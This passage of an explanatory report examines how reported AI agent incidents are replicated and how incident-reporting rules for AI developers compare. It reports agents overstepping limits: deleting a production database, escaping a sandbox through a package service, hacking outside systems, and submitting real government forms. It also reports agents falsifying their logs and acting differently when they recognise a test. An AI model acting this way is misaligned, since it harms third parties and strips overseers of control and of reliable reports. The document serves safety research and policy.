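Wang and colleagues then took 208 harmful sessions, rewound each to just before the agent first did damage, and had the same model make that decision five more times. They repeated this with single edits, such as adding a warning or removing the user's request for the step. In 118 sessions, at least one edit removed most of the harm. In 94 of these, the task had asked for the harmful step or the agent had never seen the hazard. In 42 of the other 90 sessions, most of them from DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash, the model kept taking the step even with a warning right before it. In another 14, the model seldom repeated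 the harmful step, and the remaining 34 fit none of these patterns.

Differences between replications explain 75% of the variation in harm rates, while differences between models explain only 2%. This suggests that the environment and task are the main influences, but the percentages depend on which replications and models were compared. The replications ranged from wallets to web browsers, and all five models were current ones. A wider range of models would probably have explained more of the variation.

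### What the comparison with controls can establish

A control rate of 1% or less is weaker evidence that the hazard causes the harm than it seems, because the experimenters built the controls so that the harm could not happen. If the tests use a temporary database, for example, running them cannot wipe the production records, whatever the agent decides. In a drug study, people who never took the drug can still fall ill, so researchers have to measure how much the groups differ.

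The controls are still useful because they can reveal a faulty harm check or another route to the damage. They did so in six replications where control sessions caused harm, though most of that harm occurred in two replications about shopping. But when a control works as intended, the estimated effect is nearly the same as the harm rate in the incident version. In Bouke's terms, the control sets b, the chance that a harmful attempt succeeds, to zero. The incident version lets the attempt succeed, so its harm rate mostly measures how often the agent tries.

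The message-board experiment is different because the board was still running in the control, where an agent could have found it. The warnings provide similar evidence because the hazard stayed in place and only the agent's information changed. Both show something about the agents' decisions that the builders had not fixed in advance.

A supported replication does not settle who was at fault. The Replit losses required both a shared database and an agent that ran the tests, so removing either would have prevented them. Wang's team chose to vary the database. If they had instead compared a careless model with a careful one in the same environment, the deletion could have looked like a failure of the model.

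#### Gaps in the incident reports

Few reports name the exact model or include the system prompt (the standing instructions an agent receives before the user's task). Wang and colleagues take the prompt from the product's documentation or use a generic one, and they forbid builders to add pressure, rules or hints. Four replications still contained a sentence about scoring or a deadline that was not in the source. Harm occurred at almost the same rate without that sentence (27 of 57 incident sessions) as with it (27 of 59).

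Seven replications also had controls that differed from the incident version in more than the hazard, or lacked the path by which the harm occurs. Five of the seven were among the 32 supported replications.

In a test of the building process, GPT-5.6-sol rebuilt 11 incidents from their records without seeing the existing versions. Gemini 3.5 Flash caused harm in 11 of 30 sessions with the new builds and 11 of 33 with the old ones, but the two sets agreed on whether the harm recurred for only 6 of the 11 incidents. The process seems to give a fairly stable average rate of harm, but the result for a single incident can depend on who built the test.

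The choice of incidents also matters, because Wang's team preferred cases with detailed sources, and most of the 12 replications that never reproduced the incident came from reports that left out the events leading up to the harmful step. A replication of a vague report could therefore fail because the report is false or because too little is known to rebuild the incident. Wang and colleagues state that a failed replication does not show that a report is wrong, and they suggest filling in the missing context in many plausible ways and testing each version.

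Small mistakes in a test can also introduce a new cause of the agent's behaviour. Bouke cites runs at the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, in which a faulty prompt made the task appear unsolvable to the agent. This can change an agent's behaviour considerably, as the Hugging Face incident suggests.

#### Testing a different model

Most replications test current models rather than the one in the original incident. Wang and colleagues argue that a supported result shows the harm can happen now, which may be more useful to someone deploying an agent this month. They can also rerun a replication on the original model if a report names it and the vendor still offers it.

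ROGUE-AI replicated the Hugging Face incident with Claude Haiku 4.5, whereas nearly all the agents in the attack ran on an unreleased OpenAI model. The replication could compare runs with and without a message board, but it could not show what the original agents had reasoned. METR could study that reasoning because it had access to the original transcripts. It also ran experiments during its investigation, but these did not provide ROGUE-AI's comparison.

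### Models that recognise a test

A replication also depends on the model behaving as it would in real use. A model that recognises a test may be more careful than usual, or less careful because it thinks nobody can get hurt.

Suppose a model recognises the test in 40% of sessions and causes no harm in them, but causes harm in 50% of the others. The measured harm rate would be 30%, compared with the 50% that users would experience. A matched control can't correct this, because the control's harm rate is zero whether or not the model recognises the test.

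Some evidence suggests that agents act differently depending on whether they think a target is real. Bouke reports that Google's Gemini stopped in all three of its intrusions once it recognised that the target was real. In the Anthropic incidents, Claude had been told, wrongly, that it was in a simulation. A test that looks artificial could therefore make an agent seem more dangerous than it would be on a system it knew to be real.

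To avoid revealing the purpose of the test, Wang's team ran the destructive tasks in a real command shell and gave no tool a name such as "delete_prod_db". The team also showed three models the beginning of each replication and asked which incident it came from. The models named the right incident for only 12 of the 108 replications, and those 12 reproduced about as often as the rest. Models were therefore probably not just remembering the news, but a model could still suspect a test without knowing which incident it was based on.

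The two commercial products offer another check because each has its own instructions and tools. Across ten replications, each product caused harm in 3 of 30 incident sessions, compared with 3 and 4 of 30 for the same models in ROGUE-AI's simpler setup. The similar results are encouraging, but the products ran the same invented projects, so any signs in the files that the sessions were tests were still present.

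Testing agents on real websites would avoid some signs that the setting is artificial, but it can affect people outside the experiment. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* describes three events in October 2026 involving the company Trajectory Labs. During a third-party alignment evaluation, agents probed the website of Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies AI trends, and impersonated its staff. The agents accessed no private data.

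A copy of the website would have kept such actions away from Epoch AI. But a copy may have broken links, old content or an unusual address, and an agent that notices these clues may behave differently. Researchers could vary the clues while keeping the task the same. If harm rates change with the clues, results from the copy do not reliably predict what would happen on the real site.

### Replaying real use

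A developer with logs of real sessions can avoid some of the guesswork by cutting a recorded session off just before an important decision and letting a new model continue from there. The earlier conversation, files and tool outputs come from a real user, so the model sees fewer signs of a test. These materials also supply the context that several of ROGUE-AI's failed replications lacked.

Replay becomes difficult after the model's first new action. If the original agent listed some files and the new one queries a database, the log won't contain the query's result, so the developer has to simulate it or restore a copy of the database. Wang and colleagues' single-step experiment is a short replay of this kind, using invented sessions, and avoids the problem because it looks only at the next action.

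A developer can replay sessions that ended in harm to check whether a new model repeats known mistakes. To estimate how often failures occur, the developer can replay a random sample of ordinary sessions, though rare failures require many replays. Public incident reports can't provide this rate because they don't include the total number of sessions.

The developer can test the method by using replays to predict how often a new model will fail, then comparing the prediction with the failure rate after release. The comparison works only if users give the new model tasks similar to those in the replayed sessions and the developer detects failures equally well in replay and after release. If people start trusting the new model with production databases, old sessions won't include the situations in which it could do the most damage.

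## How could findings change the way AI agents are built and run?

Evidence that a shared database puts production data at risk helps nobody until a vendor separates the databases or a customer stops sharing one. Drug regulators and aviation authorities put findings into practice by changing a drug's label, sending an alert, writing a simulator scenario or making a safety recommendation. Each route has a possible counterpart for AI agents:

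| Existing route | Possible counterpart | What exists so far |
|---|---|---|
| Drug label | System card or usage warning | Developers publish system cards and largely decide what goes in them |
| Alert message | Notice between developers | Public disclosures have had this effect; a formal exchange is still a draft |
| Simulator scenario | Rebuilt incident that a developer reruns before each release | Researchers have built suitable tests; developers don't have to run them |
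| Safety recommendation | Public request to a named developer, with a tracked reply | Politicians have made requests, but there is no system for tracking replies |

SB 53, California's law on the most advanced AI models, requires developers to publish a transparency report. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains that they can include it in the system card, the document in which a developer describes a new model's abilities, tests and known risks. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, the law sets no standard for the content. Developers only have to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks. The FDA, by contrast, can ask a company for a specific new warning after a drug is on sale.

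A warning could also go to the agent itself, since notes that stated a hazard's consequence reduced harm in Wang and colleagues' experiments.

Alerts have produced the clearest result so far. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) reports that after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident in July 2026, other developers quickly found similar incidents of their own that nobody had noticed or disclosed. Those developers learned of the problem from a public announcement, and direct notices have gone less well. According to Fischer and Presta, OpenAI waited a month to tell the Australian government that an agent had breached a Medicare statistics portal, then sent the news to a general public inbox.

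Developers could use rebuilt incidents as release tests, since Wang's team made its replications for a few dollars each. The results could then support a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, about a system's risks. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, OpenAI says it wants documentation of this kind before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, though it calls full safety cases an aspiration and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. Repeated tests share a weakness with stall training in which pilots knew what was coming. If a developer trains a model on the incidents used as tests, the model may pass without having become safer in other situations.

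Of the parts of these pipelines, safety recommendations have the weakest counterpart for AI agents. Members of Congress demanded key records from OpenAI after the Hugging Face incident, but had little success, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. The NTSB publicly tracks the status of its recommendations, but no similar record shows which of these demands OpenAI has rejected or left open.

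### Internet access after the 2026 incidents

In October 2026 OpenAI said it would no longer let frontier models use the internet during training (Campbell, 2026, *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*). It had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes a central system that can stop a training job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. The company now monitors most uses of its models, including every internal use that involves tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026).

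Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations when it disclosed its models' unintended actions on real websites. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) recounts one of these cases. A model was supposed to fill out a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August, none of which the department processed.

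Anthropic's measure fits the visa case well because, without live internet access, the model could not have reached the real form. In Bouke's terms, the measure lowers the chance that an out-of-scope attempt succeeds, but not the chance that a model makes one, such as by looking for a way around a broken page.

OpenAI's measure addresses the Hugging Face incident less completely, because those agents were not supposed to have open internet access. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that their only permitted route out was an internal service that fetched software packages, and they exploited a previously unknown flaw in it. OpenAI concluded that isolated environments alone could not contain highly capable models, which is a good reason to add monitoring.

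Both measures also have a drawback. Customers will use these agents on real websites, and tests on copies may not predict what happens there. Developers could recover some of the lost information by recording every attempt that the new barriers block.

The companies adopted these measures voluntarily and could relax them later. Some outside pressure may come from the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026, in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google, xAI and Nvidia committed to four layers of controls and audits.

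### Which incidents must developers report?

In December 2026, the main rules were as follows:

| Rule | Status | What triggers a report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York, RAISE Act | Takes effect at the start of 2027 | Essentially the same | 72 hours |
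| Illinois, SB 315 | Takes effect at the start of 2027 | Essentially the same | 72 hours |
| EU AI Act | In force | Serious incident | Without undue delay |
| US federal practices | Published October 2026 | Control incident or near miss | Voluntary |

#### California and the Hugging Face incident

Under SB 53, large developers report incidents to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, and members of the public can too. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), a developer's report must contain the nature of the incident, its date, and whether it was associated with the use of a frontier model. These details are too few to judge an incident's cause. Violations can cost a company up to $1 million, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*, and the law also protects employees who raise concerns.

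At a state hearing on 10 August 2026, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the emergency office, said the Hugging Face hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. A spokesperson for the office later told Mission Local that SB 53 was not meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company.

The law's scope helps explain that judgement. It covers incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, which the Assembly analysis puts at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The agents broke into another company's production systems, but nobody was hurt. According to Mission Local, the law also covers dangerously deceptive behaviour by a model, but only outside an evaluation, and the OpenAI agents that falsified their logs did so during one.

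The narrow scope was a political choice. San Francisco Public Press' *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* reports that lawmakers weakened a provision on hacking so that companies had to report hacking only if it caused physical harm. New York's bill also covered potential harm at that stage, but Fischer and Presta find that the version due to take effect in 2027 uses essentially California's definition. They also find that no agent breakout so far has clearly met that definition.

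#### The European Union

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office. A voluntary code of practice, which developers can follow to show that they comply, adds deadlines that depend on the harm, such as five days for the first report of a serious cybersecurity breach involving a model.

OpenAI reported the Hugging Face incident to the AI Office, which judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. Lawyers can still dispute whether OpenAI had to report it. The EU AI Act's definition of a serious incident covers death or injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of fundamental rights, and serious harm to property. The European Commission has said cybersecurity breaches count too, but that guidance isn't binding.

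#### The US federal process

No federal law clearly requires companies to report breakouts. In October 2026, the White House's new Super Intelligence Force said developers must disclose incidents immediately and move quickly to remedy any harm. At its first formal meeting, it put Emil Michael, an under secretary of war, in charge of designing a reporting process.

The next day, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published ten voluntary practices in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for advanced AI. The document defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's policies, controls or security measures.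 A control incident can happen in development, evaluation or ordinary use, and it counts even if it affects nobody outside the company. A near miss is an event that stops short of a control incident but creates a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

The Hugging Face attack fits this definition, and the Replit agent's deletion of a database during a code freeze arguably does too. An agent following an attacker's hidden instructions doesn't fit it, because the agencies count that as an instructed action. An assessor may therefore need to judge the cause of an event before deciding whether it is a control incident. Drug regulators avoid this difficulty by accepting reports on suspicion alone.

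Under these practices, developers should also try to prevent incidents by giving agents only the access a task requires, limiting communication between agents, and expecting agents to often find and exploit configuration mistakes. After an incident, developers should preserve evidence, look for the root cause and strengthen containment before the agents resume work. Hoefer notes that they should also keep tamper-resistant logs, which would address a weakness METR found in the Hugging Face records.

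### Four proposals for a wider system

In a September 2026 brief, GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, Zaheed Kara argues that current rules don't reliably ensure that incidents lead to reports, independent investigations or improvements across the industry. GovAI, a research organisation, makes seven recommendations to lawmakers:

1. Require reports of near misses.
2. Include incidents that models cause in training, evaluation and internal use.
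3. Require independent investigations of serious incidents and near misses.
4. Require more reliable ways to trace an agent to whoever is responsible for it.
5. Specify which data developers must preserve.
6. Test safe harbours, meaning legal protection for companies that report early and candidly.
7. Require developers to plan fixes, check that they carry them out, and share the lessons across the industry.

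The first two would have brought the Hugging Face incident under a reporting law. The fourth addresses Hugging Face's problem of seeing an intrusion without knowing whose model was behind it. The seventh most closely resembles how the NTSB tracks its recommendations.

The Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE) would rely on agreement between companies. Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) introduced the draft on behalf of the Open Secure AI Alliance, a group of more than 100 organisations that includes Nvidia, Cisco and Hugging Face. As Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) explains, members would report if an AI system:

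- accessed or exploited someone else's system without authorisation
- breached confidential information
- kept probing a live target after its operator suspected that it had no authorisation

Members would also report certain near misses and preserve prompts, tool calls, permissions and other records. They would warn affected organisations as soon as possible, send SAFE a confidential report within four business days, publish preliminary facts within 30 days where appropriate, and describe their fixes within 90 days. SAFE could use the reports to develop tests and detection rules for others to reuse.

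The draft's triggers are easier to apply than the federal definition because they describe what the agent did. Under the draft, an agent's belief that it was in a simulation may explain an incident but doesn't remove the duty to report it. But the focus on security leaves gaps. For example, an agent that deletes its own user's database doesn't clearly meet any of the three conditions.

In their memo for the Citizens and Technology Lab at Cornell University, Matias and Zhang object to New York's law identifying risky models by the cost and computing power of their training. They would look instead at how much autonomy an agent has, where people use it and which tools it can reach. They are particularly worried about open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In June 2026, researchers at the University of Toronto showed that such models could power a computer worm that adapts as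 it spreads. The original developer can't see what a downloaded model does, so Matias and Zhang want reporting to involve everyone in the supply chain.

Before the state laws, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, proposed the most elaborate design in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*. It combined mandatory reports for certain incidents, voluntary reports for others, and an easily accessible reporting channel for the public and journalists. An independent agency would investigate the root causes of significant incidents, and common federal standards would keep the data comparable.

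### Mandatory or voluntary?

Supporters of mandatory reporting can cite a recent case in which Google's Gemini hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test. Google disclosed this publicly almost two months later, when *The Wall Street Journal* asked. CSET adds that voluntary schemes in health care missed incidents and produced data that analysts could not compare.

Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* defends SB 53's narrow reporting duty by arguing that a law can't sensibly require reports of "dangerous behaviour" while experts still disagree on what that means. It expects the reports to help lawmakers refine the rules. But lawmakers can only learn from the reports they receive, and there may be very few, because no breakout has clearly met the threshold. A duty to report near misses would need clear definitions as well as a low threshold, because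 Bommasani and colleagues' warning about reporting systems that collect too much still applies.

Supporters of voluntary exchange say companies are willing to take part. Julien Soriano, a security executive at Nvidia, told Axios that SAFE had met "very little pushback". But Cybersecurity Dive reported that OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models had caused the best-known incidents, were not members. CSET's scheme would combine mandatory rules with voluntary reports to catch what the rules miss, so it would not depend on the most important companies choosing to join.

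### Protection for reporters or liability?

According to Hoefer, companies may hold back because a candid report records what failed, what engineers knew and when. Those details help prevent the next incident, but they are equally useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor. SAFE offers no formal legal protection against that use of reports, and GovAI proposes testing some.

The argument against protection is that developers already face little liability. The main federal hacking law requires proof that someone intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation, and Fischer and Presta observe that this requirement is hard to apply when an agent acts by itself. In a comment on the CircleID article about aviation reporting, Justin Philip Flores says it would be hard to persuade lawmakers and voters to accept immunity for AI companies after so many containment failures.

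Aviation incident reporting gives immunity only to individuals who report their own mistakes. The equivalent at an AI company might be an engineer who finds a troubling log. SB 53 already protects some employees from retaliation, and *Message Incoming* (Croxton, Robusto and colleagues, 2024) argued for such safeguards in a national reporting system. Outside researchers need protection too, according to *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Stanford CRFM, 2025), which offers legal language that developers could adopt to protect people who test their models in good faith.

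Like the aviation rules, a safe harbour for companies could limit how the report itself is used while letting authorities and victims prove the same facts from other evidence. This protection would work less well where the developer holds all the other evidence, so it would have to come with a duty to preserve logs.

### Who should investigate?

OpenAI set the limits of METR and Redwood Research's inquiry into the Hugging Face incident. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, told Mission Local that their report was good but contained little about OpenAI's organisational failures.

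*A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) would have a government agency act on incident findings. Developers would first write a "national security case" for each frontier system, then notify the agency within 24 hours of discovering an incident. Incidents would include any event that weakened a claim in the case, whether or not it caused harm. The agency could demand the information it needed and require other developers to strengthen their security.

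Government investigators would still depend on the developer's staff to explain its systems, as the NTSB depends on manufacturers. Legal powers would at least stop a company from choosing which dates and questions investigators could examine. Those powers wouldn't stop models from misleading investigators. Matias and Zhang note that reinforcement learning gives models an incentive to do so and that no reliable method exists to prevent it.

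Before the Hugging Face incident, California considered a bill, SB 1047, that would have required annual third-party audits of leading developers. Governor Newsom, who vetoed it in 2024, argued that a law focused on the largest models could give the public a false sense of security. Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, believes it would have covered the incident. OpenAI's leaders opposed SB 1047, but after the incident they called for a stronger SB 53.

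### How much should become public?

SB 53 exempts incident reports from public-records requests. State officials may share them within government, but journalists and researchers can't search the state's archive for patterns. At the August hearing, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law.

Companies have some good reasons for secrecy, since a detailed report could expose a weakness that others have yet to fix. Gabriel Accascina, the pilot who wrote the CircleID article, suggests keeping reports confidential and making the lessons public. A company could correct errors and point out specific dangers, but it would not be the only judge of whether publication is safe. NASA's practice is similar, but it also publishes many of the reports after removing names. For AI agents, researchers would also need enough detail about the circumstances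 to recreate the event.

Croxton and colleagues propose giving companies fuller access to the pooled data if they let others see redacted versions of their reports. That gives companies a reason to contribute, but independent researchers with no incidents to report could end up with less access than the developers they study.

### Are AI developers enough like airlines and drug companies?

Both of SAFE's public explanations cite NASA's reporting system, but neither clearly separates it from accident investigation. The Linux Foundation describes the NASA system as a response to accidents, but the system excludes accidents. Justin Boitano, an Nvidia vice president, compares the software around an agent to a flight recorder. The NTSB reads flight recorders, while NASA works mainly from people's written accounts. SAFE would combine incident reporting with investigation, without the NTSB's legal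 powers or the FAA's waiver of penalties.

That waiver works because pilots need a certificate that the FAA can suspend. Developers have no comparable licence, and an open-weight model can have thousands of operators who are not registered with any authority. A regulator therefore has less to offer in exchange for a report.

AI also lacks a recipient for incident reports as neutral as NASA. Croxton and colleagues proposed NIST because it sets standards but doesn't enforce them. The October practices create channels to NIST, but also to the NSA and CISA, and an official at the Department of War is designing the wider process. SAFE says no single vendor would control it, but companies drafted it, and governments would be only "non-controlling observers". Accascina wants public institutions involved from the start. He compares SAFE with the body that manages internet addresses, which took nearly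 20 years to move from US government oversight to broader international accountability.

Developers share an interest in public trust, and the large membership of the alliance behind SAFE suggests that many companies recognise this. Drug-safety reporting doesn't depend on such an interest, because the law requires drug companies to report. In the EU, they must report a serious suspected reaction even in a single patient, whereas California's law did not require a report of the Hugging Face attack.

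Flores sees a deeper difference in what outsiders can observe. Controllers and military radar operators can see an aircraft whether or not its pilot files a report, but an AI regulator has no comparable way to observe agents. His example is ROME, an agent at the Chinese company Alibaba. A cloud firewall detected its escape, and the training team assumed it was an ordinary security incident until they matched the firewall's timestamps to the agent's logs. The company described the event in a much larger research paper, and the media didn't notice for months. Accascina agrees but replies that SAFE would at least provide a common system of record where none exists.

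Victims can sometimes detect an AI agent's misbehavior independently, as radar can detect a pilot's deviation. Hugging Face detected the attack on its own systems and disclosed it before OpenAI did. But an agent that misbehaves inside its developer's network may have no outside victim to notice, and when someone runs an open-weight model on a private computer, even the developer may never find out.
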